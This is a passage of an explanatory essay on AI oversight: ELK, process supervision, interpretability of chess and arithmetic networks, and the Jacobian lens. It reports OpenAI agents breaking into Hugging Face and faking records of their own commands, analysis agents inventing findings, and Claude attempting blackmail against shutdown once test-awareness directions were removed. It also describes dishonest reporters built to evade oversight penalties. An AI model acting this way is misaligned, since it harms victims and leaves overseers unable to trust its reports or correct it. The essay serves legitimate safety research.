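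*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) identifies when rewarding an agent's steps doesn't worsen the final outcome. At any point in a run, an agent that maximises its total process reward will always choose an action that leads to the best final outcome if, and only if, every action that leads to a worse one has a strictly lower total. If a worse action has the highest total, the agent will do worse, and if it ties for the highest, the agent might.

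In the vault, though, developers can measure only how the video looks. If the model can reach the top score through either a forgery or a real success, process rewards can favour the real success without lowering the score. If it can reach the top score only through a forgery, process rewards can rule that out only by violating the condition, so the owner has to accept a worse score on purpose. *Agentic In-Context Learning* also mentions potential-based shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate progress without changing which actions are best. This is useful when developers trust the outcome measure, but in the vault it would leave the forgery as attractive as before.

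Process-based supervision also needs somebody who can tell a good step from a bad one. Steps in mathematics are unusually easy to judge. *Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026) points out that long-form writing is much harder, since a passage can continue in many acceptable ways and there is usually no single correct label. Its method scores segments of text by their quality. A step in a vault's defence, such as opening a valve, seems closer to a sentence in an essay than to a line of algebra, because whether it is good depends on what comes later.

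Agents can also satisfy a procedure only superficially. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes agents that call the required tools but don't really use what the tools return. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* identifies a related weakness in step-by-step grading, which usually relies on text that the model itself has written. It proposes judging progress by signals from external systems instead. That is a good idea for software, where a test either passes or fails, but the owner of the vault would be relying on sensors again.

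### Planning inside a network

The vault's planner is a separate program, so the owner can at least count the plans it considers, limit its search and keep a list of the plans it rejects. If a neural network plans within its own activations, the owner has no such list. The best evidence that networks can plan this way comes from chess.

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. Given a position, the network assigns a probability to every legal move without trying any of them out, and it still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for traces of future moves on the squares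 where those moves would happen.

Researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that the chess network Leela solves and a weaker version of it fails. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network chooses the knight move because it leads to checkmate, what it computes about h4 should affect that choice before any piece has moved.

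To test this, Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a puzzle but replaced the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this in the tenth layer, on the square where the player's *second* move would land, had an average effect large enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Doing it on the most influential unrelated square would have lowered the probability only to about 37%.

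They also found a part of the network that often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one of its attention weights to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the whole network, was enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a network's activations, to predict the player's second move. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random parameters.

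This is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines of play, which is what people usually mean by search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and that it seems to consider more than one sequence of moves. Both findings depend heavily on the position.

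*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the earlier tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network seems to find the solution partway through its computation and then lose it. The paper concludes that learned priors can override look-ahead, so that the network plays a move its own planning doesn't support. An overseer who could read a plan from the activations would therefore still have to find out whether the network was going to follow it.

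Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that chess may favour look-ahead more than most tasks do. The version of Leela they studied was also trained on the results of an earlier model's explicit search, which may have made it unusually likely to learn to plan. Still, language models seem to plan at least sometimes, since researchers have found one choosing a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it.

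None of this shows that a network will plan to deceive anyone, and a chess engine has no camera to tamper with. Hidden plans may also be understandable to people, since grandmasters have learned some of the concepts that researchers extracted from another chess program, AlphaZero. More worryingly, Jenner and colleagues left out the puzzles that Leela gets wrong, because it would be hard to show that the network was considering some other line without knowing which line to look for. For the puzzles they kept, they could look for the known solution, but the overseer of a superhuman planner would have no known solution to look for.

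### Reviewing what an agent has done

Overseers can also fail to check a plan because it is too long. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the break-in while it was happening. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the company had to reconstruct the agents' activity afterwards and had outside advisers validate the key findings.

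METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed account of how difficult such a reconstruction can be. Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments that language models process).

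Three people couldn't read all that in six days. They gave most of the work to other AI agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were themselves hard to follow and often didn't highlight the most important findings.

The reviewers could still reconstruct the order of the main events, and they concluded that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model. To check whether they had the right transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that sent it. From this, they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the reviewers worked out approximate ones and tested their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

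The reviewers were much less sure about the agents' reasoning and motives, because they often had to rely on what the analysis agents told them. Excerpts from the transcripts made little sense without the surrounding context, so spot checks were slow. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewers took a while to notice some of these errors and expect they missed others.

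The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a plainly malicious action without making that clear. When the reviewers asked another for a second opinion, it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem. METR found no case in which an analysis agent lied, but isn't confident that it would have noticed. The records were not entirely reliable either, since in more than 7% of the transcripts an agent had faked part of the record of its own commands. The faked entries that METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but its automated sweep had missed some of them.

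From the start, the reviewers couldn't question the main model or run experiments on it, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. The agreed scope also left out how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

The reviewers ended up in much the same position as the owner of the vault. They asked an AI what had happened, and they could check its answer properly only by doing the reading they had asked it to do. This was not because the plans were too clever for people to understand. METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' mistakes, and much of the agents' reasoning was in recognisable English.

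Commenters on the review, which was posted to the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, disagreed about how much this matters. One critic argued that the method would fail catastrophically if the models were scheming together, because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident it was helping to investigate. Another worried that no single transcript would reveal coordination between agents, and that an employee responsible for hundreds of them would see only summaries of summaries. A more optimistic commenter thought that the agents' reasoning was still reasonably legible and that companies should monitor far more of it.

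METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, preferably by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This would help after an incident has happened. Process-based supervision is more demanding, because someone has to judge each step during training before rewarding it. For runs as long as these, the judge would almost certainly be another AI model, and its overseers would need a way to tell whether its judgements were honest.

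## How do models store what they know, and how far is that from human concepts?

An overseer who doubts a model's judgement could compare it with what the model has worked out internally, if anyone knew how to read the model's activations. The format of those activations results from training, not from an engineer's choice. Training changes a network's parameters in whatever way improves its predictions, even if nobody can read the resulting format.

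### Compression and superposition

A language model learns from far more text than its parameters could store word for word, so training favours regularities that help predict many passages, and details that don't help tend to be lost. The vault's predictor would probably track the diamond's location, because that affects what the camera shows. Training wouldn't favour tracking who legally owns the diamond, because ownership doesn't affect the footage, and a reporter can't elicit information the predictor never computed.

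In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks small enough to draw, to see what happens when a network has too little room for everything it needs to represent. One network received five numbers, compressed them into two, and then had to reconstruct the original five. Each number stood for a feature, meaning a property of the input that a network might represent, such as whether a photograph contains a dog's snout. Some features counted more than others toward the network's score.

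The network had five features to store and only two numbers, or dimensions, to store them in. When the features were nearly always present, it kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, and at 90% it kept all five. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

It works because two numbers define a point on a flat surface, and each feature can have its own direction on that surface. The network adds up the arrows for the features that are present. To check for one feature, it measures how far the total points in that feature's direction. If *f* is the list of features, *W* the table of directions and *x* the stored numbers, the calculation is

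*x* = *Wf*, and then *f*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*x* + *b*),

where *f*′ is the reconstruction, *b* is a small adjustment to each reading, and ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into zero.

The network arranged its five directions like the corners of a pentagon, with neighbours 72° apart. If each direction is an arrow of length 1 and only one feature is present, that feature's reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are 0.31 (the cosine of 72°), and the other two are −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative values to zero leaves only the correct feature.

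The trick fails if two features that aren't neighbours are present together. Each reads only 0.19 because their directions partly oppose each other, while the absent feature between them reads 0.62. After the subtraction, the network's output includes the absent feature and neither of the real ones. If each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will coincide about 8% of the time. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes this interference as distortion traded for more capacity, much as a compressed image loses fine detail to save space.

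Interference is much milder in large networks, because a space with many dimensions has room for many nearly perpendicular directions. In a space with *m* dimensions, the squares of a random direction's cosines with the *m* axes add up to 1. No axis is special, so each square averages 1/*m*, and the typical cosine between two random directions is √(1/*m*). In 1,000 dimensions that is about 0.03, compared with 0.31 between neighbouring directions in the pentagon.

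*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) predicts overlaps of this size in networks that rely heavily on superposition. It also describes some very regular arrangements that fit about *m*²/2 directions into *m* dimensions, or about half a million directions in 1,000 dimensions. If the network can tolerate a fixed amount of overlap, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Even among directions picked at random in 1,000 dimensions, only about two pairs in a million have a cosine beyond ±0.15.

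The network still can't use many of these directions at once. If *k* other features are present at full strength, their interference typically adds up to √(*k*/1,000) times the signal. With 25 other features present, this is about 0.16, which a network can filter out, but with 1,000 the interference is as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works well when each scene or sentence involves only a tiny fraction of what the model knows about.

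Single neurons are a poor place for an overseer to look, because a neuron's activation is only one coordinate of the total, and many unrelated features contribute to it. Elhage and colleagues report that neurons with one clean meaning seem to be rare in large language models. The features may still be recoverable, since mathematicians have known for some time how to reconstruct a long list of numbers from a short one when most of the long list's entries are zero. But someone first has to find the directions that represent the features. Elhage and colleagues say they don't know how much of what they saw in toy networks carries over to real ones.

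### A network that adds by rotating

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) almost completely deciphered a small network that they had trained to add modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 is 37.

The network was a small transformer, the kind of network that language models use. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the others. After roughly 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all of the others right, so it must have learned a method.

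The method places the numbers around a circle, though not in order. Each number is 14/113 of a full turn further round than the one before it. To add 100 and 50, the network goes through these steps:

- It converts each number into the sine and cosine of its angle. Fourteen times 100 leaves a remainder of 44 when divided by 113, so 100 sits 44/113 of the way round. By the same calculation, 50 sits 22/113 of the way round.
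- It combines them with the identities from school trigonometry, cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*. This gives the sine and cosine of the combined angle, which is 66/113 of a turn.
- It scores each possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w* is 14/113 of a turn. The score is highest for the number that sits at 66/113, which is 37.

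One circle would leave very little margin for error. The correct answer, 37, scores 1, while 45, which sits next to it on this circle, scores 0.998. But the network uses five circles, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. If all five circles count equally, 37 scores 5 in total and 45 scores about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output made its performance much worse. Keeping only those five improved its performance, cutting its loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was apparently noise. When they replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas, the network's accuracy didn't change.

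The network ended up with this method because training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and the circular method needs smaller parameters than a table of nearly 4,000 answers. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums. Over the next 8,000, the circular method gradually formed, although the network's scores on both the training sums and new ones hardly changed. Then the memorised answers faded. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the network only memorised the sums.

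This is literal compression, and it produced a code that hardly anyone would have guessed. A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more.

### The same idea in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three mid-sized language models that had not been trained specifically to do sums. Of the 10,000 possible sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1-8B got 98.0%.

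All three store a number as a position along a line and a position on each of four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The activations for a number *a* are roughly a fixed linear function of *a* and of cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the structure a generalised helix.

Addition then works by rotation. To add 37 and 48, the model starts at 7 on the circle of ten, moves 8 places, and arrives at 5. The circle of two makes the answer odd, because 37 is odd and 48 is even. The circle of 100 puts the answer near 85. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use circles because a position on a line is too noisy to give exact answers, for the same reason people add with decimal digits instead of a slide rule.

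To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced the activations for that number with those the helix formula gives for the right number, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. Copying in the real activations for the right number raised the score by 8.34 at the best layer, and using the formula raised it by 7.21. A standard statistical summary of the activations, with as many dimensions as the formula, raised it by 6.13.

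The decoding is incomplete, though. Kantamneni and Tegmark could show which parts of GPT-J turn the two input helices into the helix for the answer, but not how those parts do it. They suspect the parts use the same trigonometric identities, but couldn't isolate them. The helix formula also works less well on other tasks. When the model had to multiply by 1.5, the formula gave 5.16 out of a possible 7.86, which was worse than the statistical summary. The activations for numbers therefore probably contain something else that nobody has described.

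Nikankin and colleagues offered a rival account in 2024, arguing that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb in particular neurons rather than a single algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark make a good case that the helix matters for addition, but they accept that rotation may be only one of several methods models combine.

It is reasonable to find these results encouraging. Although the format was unfamiliar, people worked out what it meant and found that the mathematics was old and well understood.

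But the researchers had advantages that the vault's owner wouldn't have. They knew what the task was and which number each set of activations stood for, so they could put the activations for 0, 1, 2 and so on in order and look for a pattern. The owner doesn't know when a sophisticated forgery is taking place, so he can't sort activations that way. Nanda and colleagues also needed a great deal of slow, manual work to analyze a network with a single layer and a single task, and they say that larger models will require automated methods.

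### Three kinds of ontology mismatch

The models in these experiments share a concept with people, such as number, but store it in an unfamiliar form, such as a helix. A good enough translation would solve that problem. In an ontology mismatch, the model might have nothing that translates to the concept the overseer is asking about.

Christiano and colleagues describe three forms this could take. In one, the model describes the world at a lower level than people do. The owner thinks about diamonds and pedestals, while the model calculates with atoms. The positions of the atoms still determine whether the diamond is on the pedestal, but working that out takes a long and complicated calculation. They use this picture for their simplified examples but don't think it is very likely.

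The model might also use higher-level concepts than people do. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that makes long-term predictions from strange principles about how ideas and societies develop, without ever considering what any individual believes or wants. In the vault example, a predictor might similarly forecast the footage from patterns in the market for stolen gems, with no variable for any particular burglar. It could work out the answer if the owner asked whether someone was in the room, but it wouldn't have done so already.

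Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the model's internal variables are neither lower-level nor higher-level than human concepts, and a person wouldn't recognise them as concepts at all. They illustrate this with existing language models, whose internals contain some structures that researchers recognise and many that they don't. The dispute over how models do arithmetic is a mild version of the same uncertainty. A researcher can explain addition by rotation in a paragraph, but if a model adds with thousands of overlapping rules of thumb, there may be no explanation much shorter than a list of the rules.

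A mismatch between a model's concepts and human ones can affect whether training produces an honest reporter, because a longer translation between them may be harder to learn. It also affects how much an overseer can read directly from the model's activations, and people disagree about how much that will be.

### Will models come to share our concepts?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth expects the concepts of AI models and humans to overlap a good deal. His natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the observation that most details of a system matter only to its immediate surroundings. For example, the temperature and pressure of a gas matter to someone across the room, but the path of each molecule doesn't. A person or neural network that has to predict events at a distance therefore has a reason to keep track of temperature. Wentworth suggests that many everyday concepts are summaries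 of this kind, and that very different minds will learn roughly the same ones.

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They suggest that models' internal representations grow more alike as the models become more capable, even if one model learns from pictures and another from text, because both are modelling the same world. They compare models by checking whether they treat the same things as similar. For example, if an image model puts its photograph of a lion near its photograph of a tiger, a language model agrees if it puts the two captions near each other. They found that agreement tended to increase with capability, though it remained far from complete.

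On the other side, Christiano and colleagues think it possible that models will become less comprehensible as they reach and surpass human abilities. They allow that current models may think mostly in human concepts that we have yet to find. A plausible reason for concern is that human concepts have to fit into human memory and survive being put into words, and a model has neither limitation. Elhage and colleagues make a similar point about AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. If it has discovered some important chemical structure, people may not understand it at first.

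These expectations conflict less than they seem to, because a superhuman model could have most of our concepts and many others besides. The vault's owner needs the facts they ask about to stay explicit in the model as it improves, and temperature and the location of a large diamond are more likely than most facts to stay explicit. It also matters whether models agree with people or only with each other. Two image models could converge on a way of describing the world that no person has ever used, and a comparison between them would count this as a success.

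Arithmetic offers a small test of convergence because researchers have looked for the same code in quite different networks. Nanda and colleagues got broadly the same result when they changed the random starting point, the number of layers and the number at which counting starts again. All three language models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied use the helix. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images by removing noise. After learning modular addition from images, the model also had periodic features, which it combined using trigonometric identities.

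The networks differ more in how they use the circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that some one-layer transformers add by a different method, called "Pizza". The helix for the answer matters less in Llama than in the other two language models. The model Gemma 2 reads numbers one digit at a time, so it must need an additional method to combine the digits.

Even the agreement on circles is weak evidence about how a model would represent theft or forgery in the vault. Modular addition has an exact repeating structure that any efficient method is likely to exploit, but those concepts have no such structure. The tests also can't show what happens when a model surpasses people, because none of these networks was better than people at the task.

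### What a model can put into words

Another approach is to examine how much of a single model's internal state corresponds to words. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), mainly with the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They calculated how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect what the model says, either immediately or later in the text. In symbols, they computed

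*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*,

where *h* stands for the activations at the chosen layer and *h*_final for those at the last layer, which the model converts into scores for each possible next token. The average covers many positions in 1,000 passages. It picks out directions that tend to make the model say a word across many contexts, and not just in one. The result is a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens, and they call the part of the activations that a few of these directions can account for the J-space.

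In the middle layers, about 25 of the J-space's directions are typically active at once, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. But they have a large effect on what the model does. When the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appears in the J-space although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar replacements changed the answer as intended in 70% of 50 such questions.

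In a further test, the researchers built a representation of each unspoken concept without using the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside part redirected the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the outside part, which was much larger, redirected it in 28%, or 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

The model also uses the activations outside the J-space. Given a passage in Spanish, it could name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the passage. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space changed the first two answers (the author went from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo), but the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish. The model evidently also represented the language in another form, which it used to write the continuation.

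An experiment with line lengths bears more directly on honesty. When the model continues a text with regular line breaks, it has to keep track of how long the lines are, but no numbers appear in the J-space. If someone asks how long a line is, numbers appear there, and changing them changes the answer. So the model was using an ordinary human quantity that was missing from the part of its state it can report until someone asked about it.

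Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-space directions at each position. In the strongest version of this experiment, the model scored close to zero on questions that require an unspoken intermediate step, but it classified sentiment, judged grammar and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working. Most of the features identified outside the J-space seem to concern syntax and bookkeeping.

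Even for familiar concepts, only about 6–7% of the representation typically lies inside the J-space, so we can't conclude that 90% of the model's state is alien. The lens can find only concepts named by a single token, so "prompt injection", a type of attack on AI systems, appears as two separate words. Some readings make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether they are noise or real concepts they don't recognise. They also don't know whether the first third of the layers contains nothing the model could put into words, or whether the lens just doesn't work there.

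The J-space can still reveal things a model doesn't say. In one test, Claude could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space, and the model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. An overseer who read only the original answers would have missed that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test.

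People outside the research team have started to scrutinize the work. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, discuss it in light of the neuroscientific theory that inspired it, in which the brain makes a small part of its activity widely available for reasoning and speech. Their questions led to some changes during the research. *J-Space*, a Hugging Face explainer, tries a small example on an open model. It concludes that the finding doesn't settle whether Claude has subjective experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that.

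The most serious limitation for the vault's owner is that the lens produces a list of words, not a statement. If it showed "diamond", "photograph" and "gone", he couldn't tell whether the diamond or the photograph was gone. A word can also appear without the model believing anything about it. When the researchers told Claude to think about citrus fruit while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" appeared. Even telling it to ignore a subject made that subject more likely to appear than giving it no instruction. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might run outside the J-space, as the Spanish continuation did.

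## Does an unfamiliar internal format make honest answers harder to learn?

Even if nobody can read a predictor's activations, developers can try to train a reporter that translates them. When the predictor's concepts are close to human ones, the translation can be very short. For instance, if the predictor records what is at each position (*x*, *y*, *z*), a programmer could write a few lines of code to check whether the diamond's position is inside the vault.

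The human simulator needs much more than that, because it has to contain a person's beliefs about diamonds, cameras and thieves, as well as a procedure for inferring a video's likely causes. If developers could make training favour short reporters, they would probably get the honest one. But the translation gets longer as the predictor's concepts move away from human ones, while the human simulator stays the same length.

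Christiano and colleagues call the task of working out how a predictor's model of the world corresponds to a person's "ontology identification". They credit researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with being interested in it much earlier. They see it as one part of ELK, and in 2021 they were unsure whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. Much of the rest concerns predictors that do their own learning or planning while making a forecast.

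### Builders and breakers

Christiano and colleagues test ideas by playing a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a world where that method might fail, including how the predictor and the people in that world reason. The builder explains what an honest reporter would do there, and the breaker describes a dishonest one that training could produce instead. The builder can demand more detail and try to show that the breaker's story contradicts itself or that training would find the honest reporter. If the builder can't show either, they have to propose something else, even if the story is unlikely.

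The standard is strict because a method that works for AI at roughly the human level might stop working soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and no time to invent another. Christiano and colleagues also think worst-case research may be easier in some ways, because they can reason about very simple examples instead of waiting for experiments.

Most of their proposals add a penalty to the training loss:

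loss = error on the labelled questions + *λ* × penalty,

where *λ* sets how much the penalty counts. They assume that the labels contain no mistakes. The direct translator and the human simulator then have the same error, and training favours whichever has the lower penalty.

### Penalising long or slow reporters

The simplest penalty is on complexity. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the human simulator takes 1,000,000 bits to write down regardless of how the predictor works, while the direct translator takes 20,000 bits for each level of abstraction between the predictor's concepts and the person's. With one level, the direct translator is 50 times shorter. With ten levels, it takes 200,000 bits and is still five times shorter. At 50 levels the two are equally long, and beyond that the penalty favours the human simulator.

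Fifty neat levels are hard to imagine. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a person who wants to know how many people are in a room and a predictor that thinks in terms of physics. They put only four levels between the two: rigid bodies, molecules, atoms and fields. Those would take 80,000 bits. They concede that the example "isn't particularly realistic" and that nobody could extend it forever, because the physical world has finite complexity, but they think translation may already be complicated for existing networks. The figure of 20,000 bits per level is also a guess, and a single level could take more than a million bits if the predictor's concepts were messy enough.

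Developers could shorten the translation by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is. If translation then took 1,000 bits per level, and the human simulator still needed nearly all of its model of a person, the honest reporter would be shorter up to 1,000 levels. Developers could also use a reporter they trusted on one question to help train a more general one, by requiring the two to agree. The breaker replies that there is no obvious limit to how complicated even a single concept could be in the predictor's terms.

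The human simulator might also need fewer bits than it seems to, because it could reuse what the predictor has learned about people. If reuse reduced the simulator to 100,000 bits, it would be simpler than translating once there were more than five levels. Christiano and colleagues put less emphasis on this possibility, because even for a reporter that can't reuse anything, modeling people from scratch may still be easier than translating.

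One exact example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are, and every other cell dies or stays dead. These rules are the entire physics of an imaginary world whose inhabitants see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. From changes in these totals, they infer that objects exist, including one of size 5 that moves diagonally.

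The predictor tracks every cell. To report an object, the direct translator needs a description of the pattern of cells that makes it up. This is easy for an object with five cells. For an object that fills a 300 by 300 square, the translator might need a picture of up to 90,000 bits, while the inhabitants could still describe the object as something that drifts diagonally. If most familiar objects were this large, the translator could be longer than the human simulator. It could also be slower, because it has to compare the pattern with the grid cell by cell.

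A penalty on computing time is more promising in other settings. The human simulator has to do new inference for every question, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. If the predictor had ten trillion variables, looking things up might take a long time, while the simulator's work would not increase. But the translator may also avoid more work, since a larger predictor has already done more of the inference.

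To exploit this, developers would need training questions that are very hard to answer from the video but easy for anyone who knows what happened. If a thief leaves an encrypted note, for example, asking what it says wouldn't help. The human simulator can't work that out, but the predictor probably can't either, so the honest reporter has no advantage. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that someone could build a suitable set of questions.

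### Penalising what a reporter reads

The predictor usually computes what happens to the diamond before it computes what the camera will show. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond in minute 2, and the screen rips in minute 9. If the predictor simulates events in order, the direct translator can answer once the simulation reaches minute 2. The human simulator needs the simulation to reach minute 9, because its answer depends on whether the viewer will notice. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for the amount of computation the predictor used to produce the activations that the reporter reads. They would also have to penalise the reporter's own computation, since the reporter could otherwise redo the predictor's work from its inputs.

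The counterexample changes the order of events so that the robber hacks the camera in minute 2, too well for any viewer ever to notice, and decides in minute 5 whether to take the diamond. It is now certain what a viewer will believe three minutes before it is certain whether the diamond is safe. A reporter could stop as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be safe or that a person will think so. It would answer "safe" in minute 2 and have a lower penalty than the honest reporter. If this shortcut ever saves time during training, training can favour it.

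Developers could also penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator is specific to one predictor. To check for a diamond, it might compare the predictor's 38th variable with its 187th, so its answers would be gibberish with a predictor that uses those variables for something else. The human simulator reads only the video and the actions, so it works with any predictor that stores those in the same way. One reason for this penalty is that a good direct translator contains a lot of information about its predictor. Describing the two together might therefore take fewer bits than describing the predictor and the human simulator.

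A dishonest reporter can avoid this penalty by checking for one particular predictor. It compares a small part of the predictor's computation with what that predictor would compute, then simulates a person if they match and outputs nonsense if they don't. It therefore works with only that predictor. The reporter has to contain a description of the predictor, which would be long if the predictor were complicated. But the Game of Life predictor applies only three short rules, so the check is simple, even though translation can be long and slow because the rules apply to an enormous number of cells.

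A realistic predictor would also need a description of how its world starts out, including what people are like, and that description would take many bits. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work, but they consider the question open.

### Comparing answers across many cases

The human simulator considers each video separately, so its answers might be inconsistent. It might report tampering when a clue is visible and deny it in a nearly identical case where none is visible. Christiano and colleagues also describe a subtler sign, based on how often two answers occur together.

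Suppose the vault stops a robber 1% of the time, and 1% of the time tampering makes the diamond look safe. Some plans repeatedly access the same memory location, which can corrupt neighbouring locations and eventually the camera. The predictor has learned this and gives these plans a 49% chance of tampering. A person can see the repeated access but doesn't know that it matters, and still puts the chance of tampering at 1%.

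So the video shows a safe diamond in about half of these cases. When it does, the person concludes that either the defence worked or somebody tampered with the camera. She thinks the two explanations are equally likely and that both together are very unlikely. Over all these cases, the human simulator therefore gives each explanation a probability of about 25%. If tampering and a successful defence were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time, but the simulator gives this a probability well under 1%. The direct translator gives tampering 49%, a successful defence 1% and both about 0.5%, which is consistent with independence. Developers could penalise the simulator's departure from independence without understanding what the memory access does.

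A reporter could escape by starting with simulated human answers and adjusting them until the pattern disappears. It would have to know where people's expectations are wrong, but a model only twice as large as the human one might be enough to find those mistakes, even if the predictor were a trillion times as large. Christiano and colleagues admit that this argument is "very far from watertight", and think that some consistency check might make honesty much easier than cheating.

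If they had to protect a powerful AI at short notice, they would use all these penalties at once. They would train many reporters, with different penalties and different data, and reject a plan if any reporter reported tampering, so one honest reporter would be enough. If each of five reporters had an independent 30% chance of being honest, the chance that at least one was honest would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because a predictor that is hard to translate makes honesty harder for all five. The method also fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another.

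Christiano and colleagues were most excited by the idea of asking *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room at minute 10 to be there at minute 11. If the predictor has a neuron for each of these facts and a strong connection between the two, the direct translator's answers agree because of how the predictor works, whereas the human simulator's answers agree because it looks for a coherent story. Developers could favour reporters whose consistency comes from the predictor, but Christiano and colleagues could not say precisely what would count as a reason. The Alignment Research Center's later work on detecting anomalies in a model's behaviour also depends on explaining why a model produces its outputs.

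### The prize

The Alignment Research Center asked the public for better ideas in January and February 2022. *ELK prize results* (2022) reports that the centre received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The judges assessed whether a proposal got past every counterexample that the centre had already listed. They found new counterexamples to the winners, so a prize didn't mean that a proposal worked.

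One proposal, which received only an honourable mention, was to reward reporters for answers that change with the predictor's state. Suppose two plans lead to the same video, but only one keeps the diamond safe. Unlike the human simulator, the direct translator gives different answers for the two plans.

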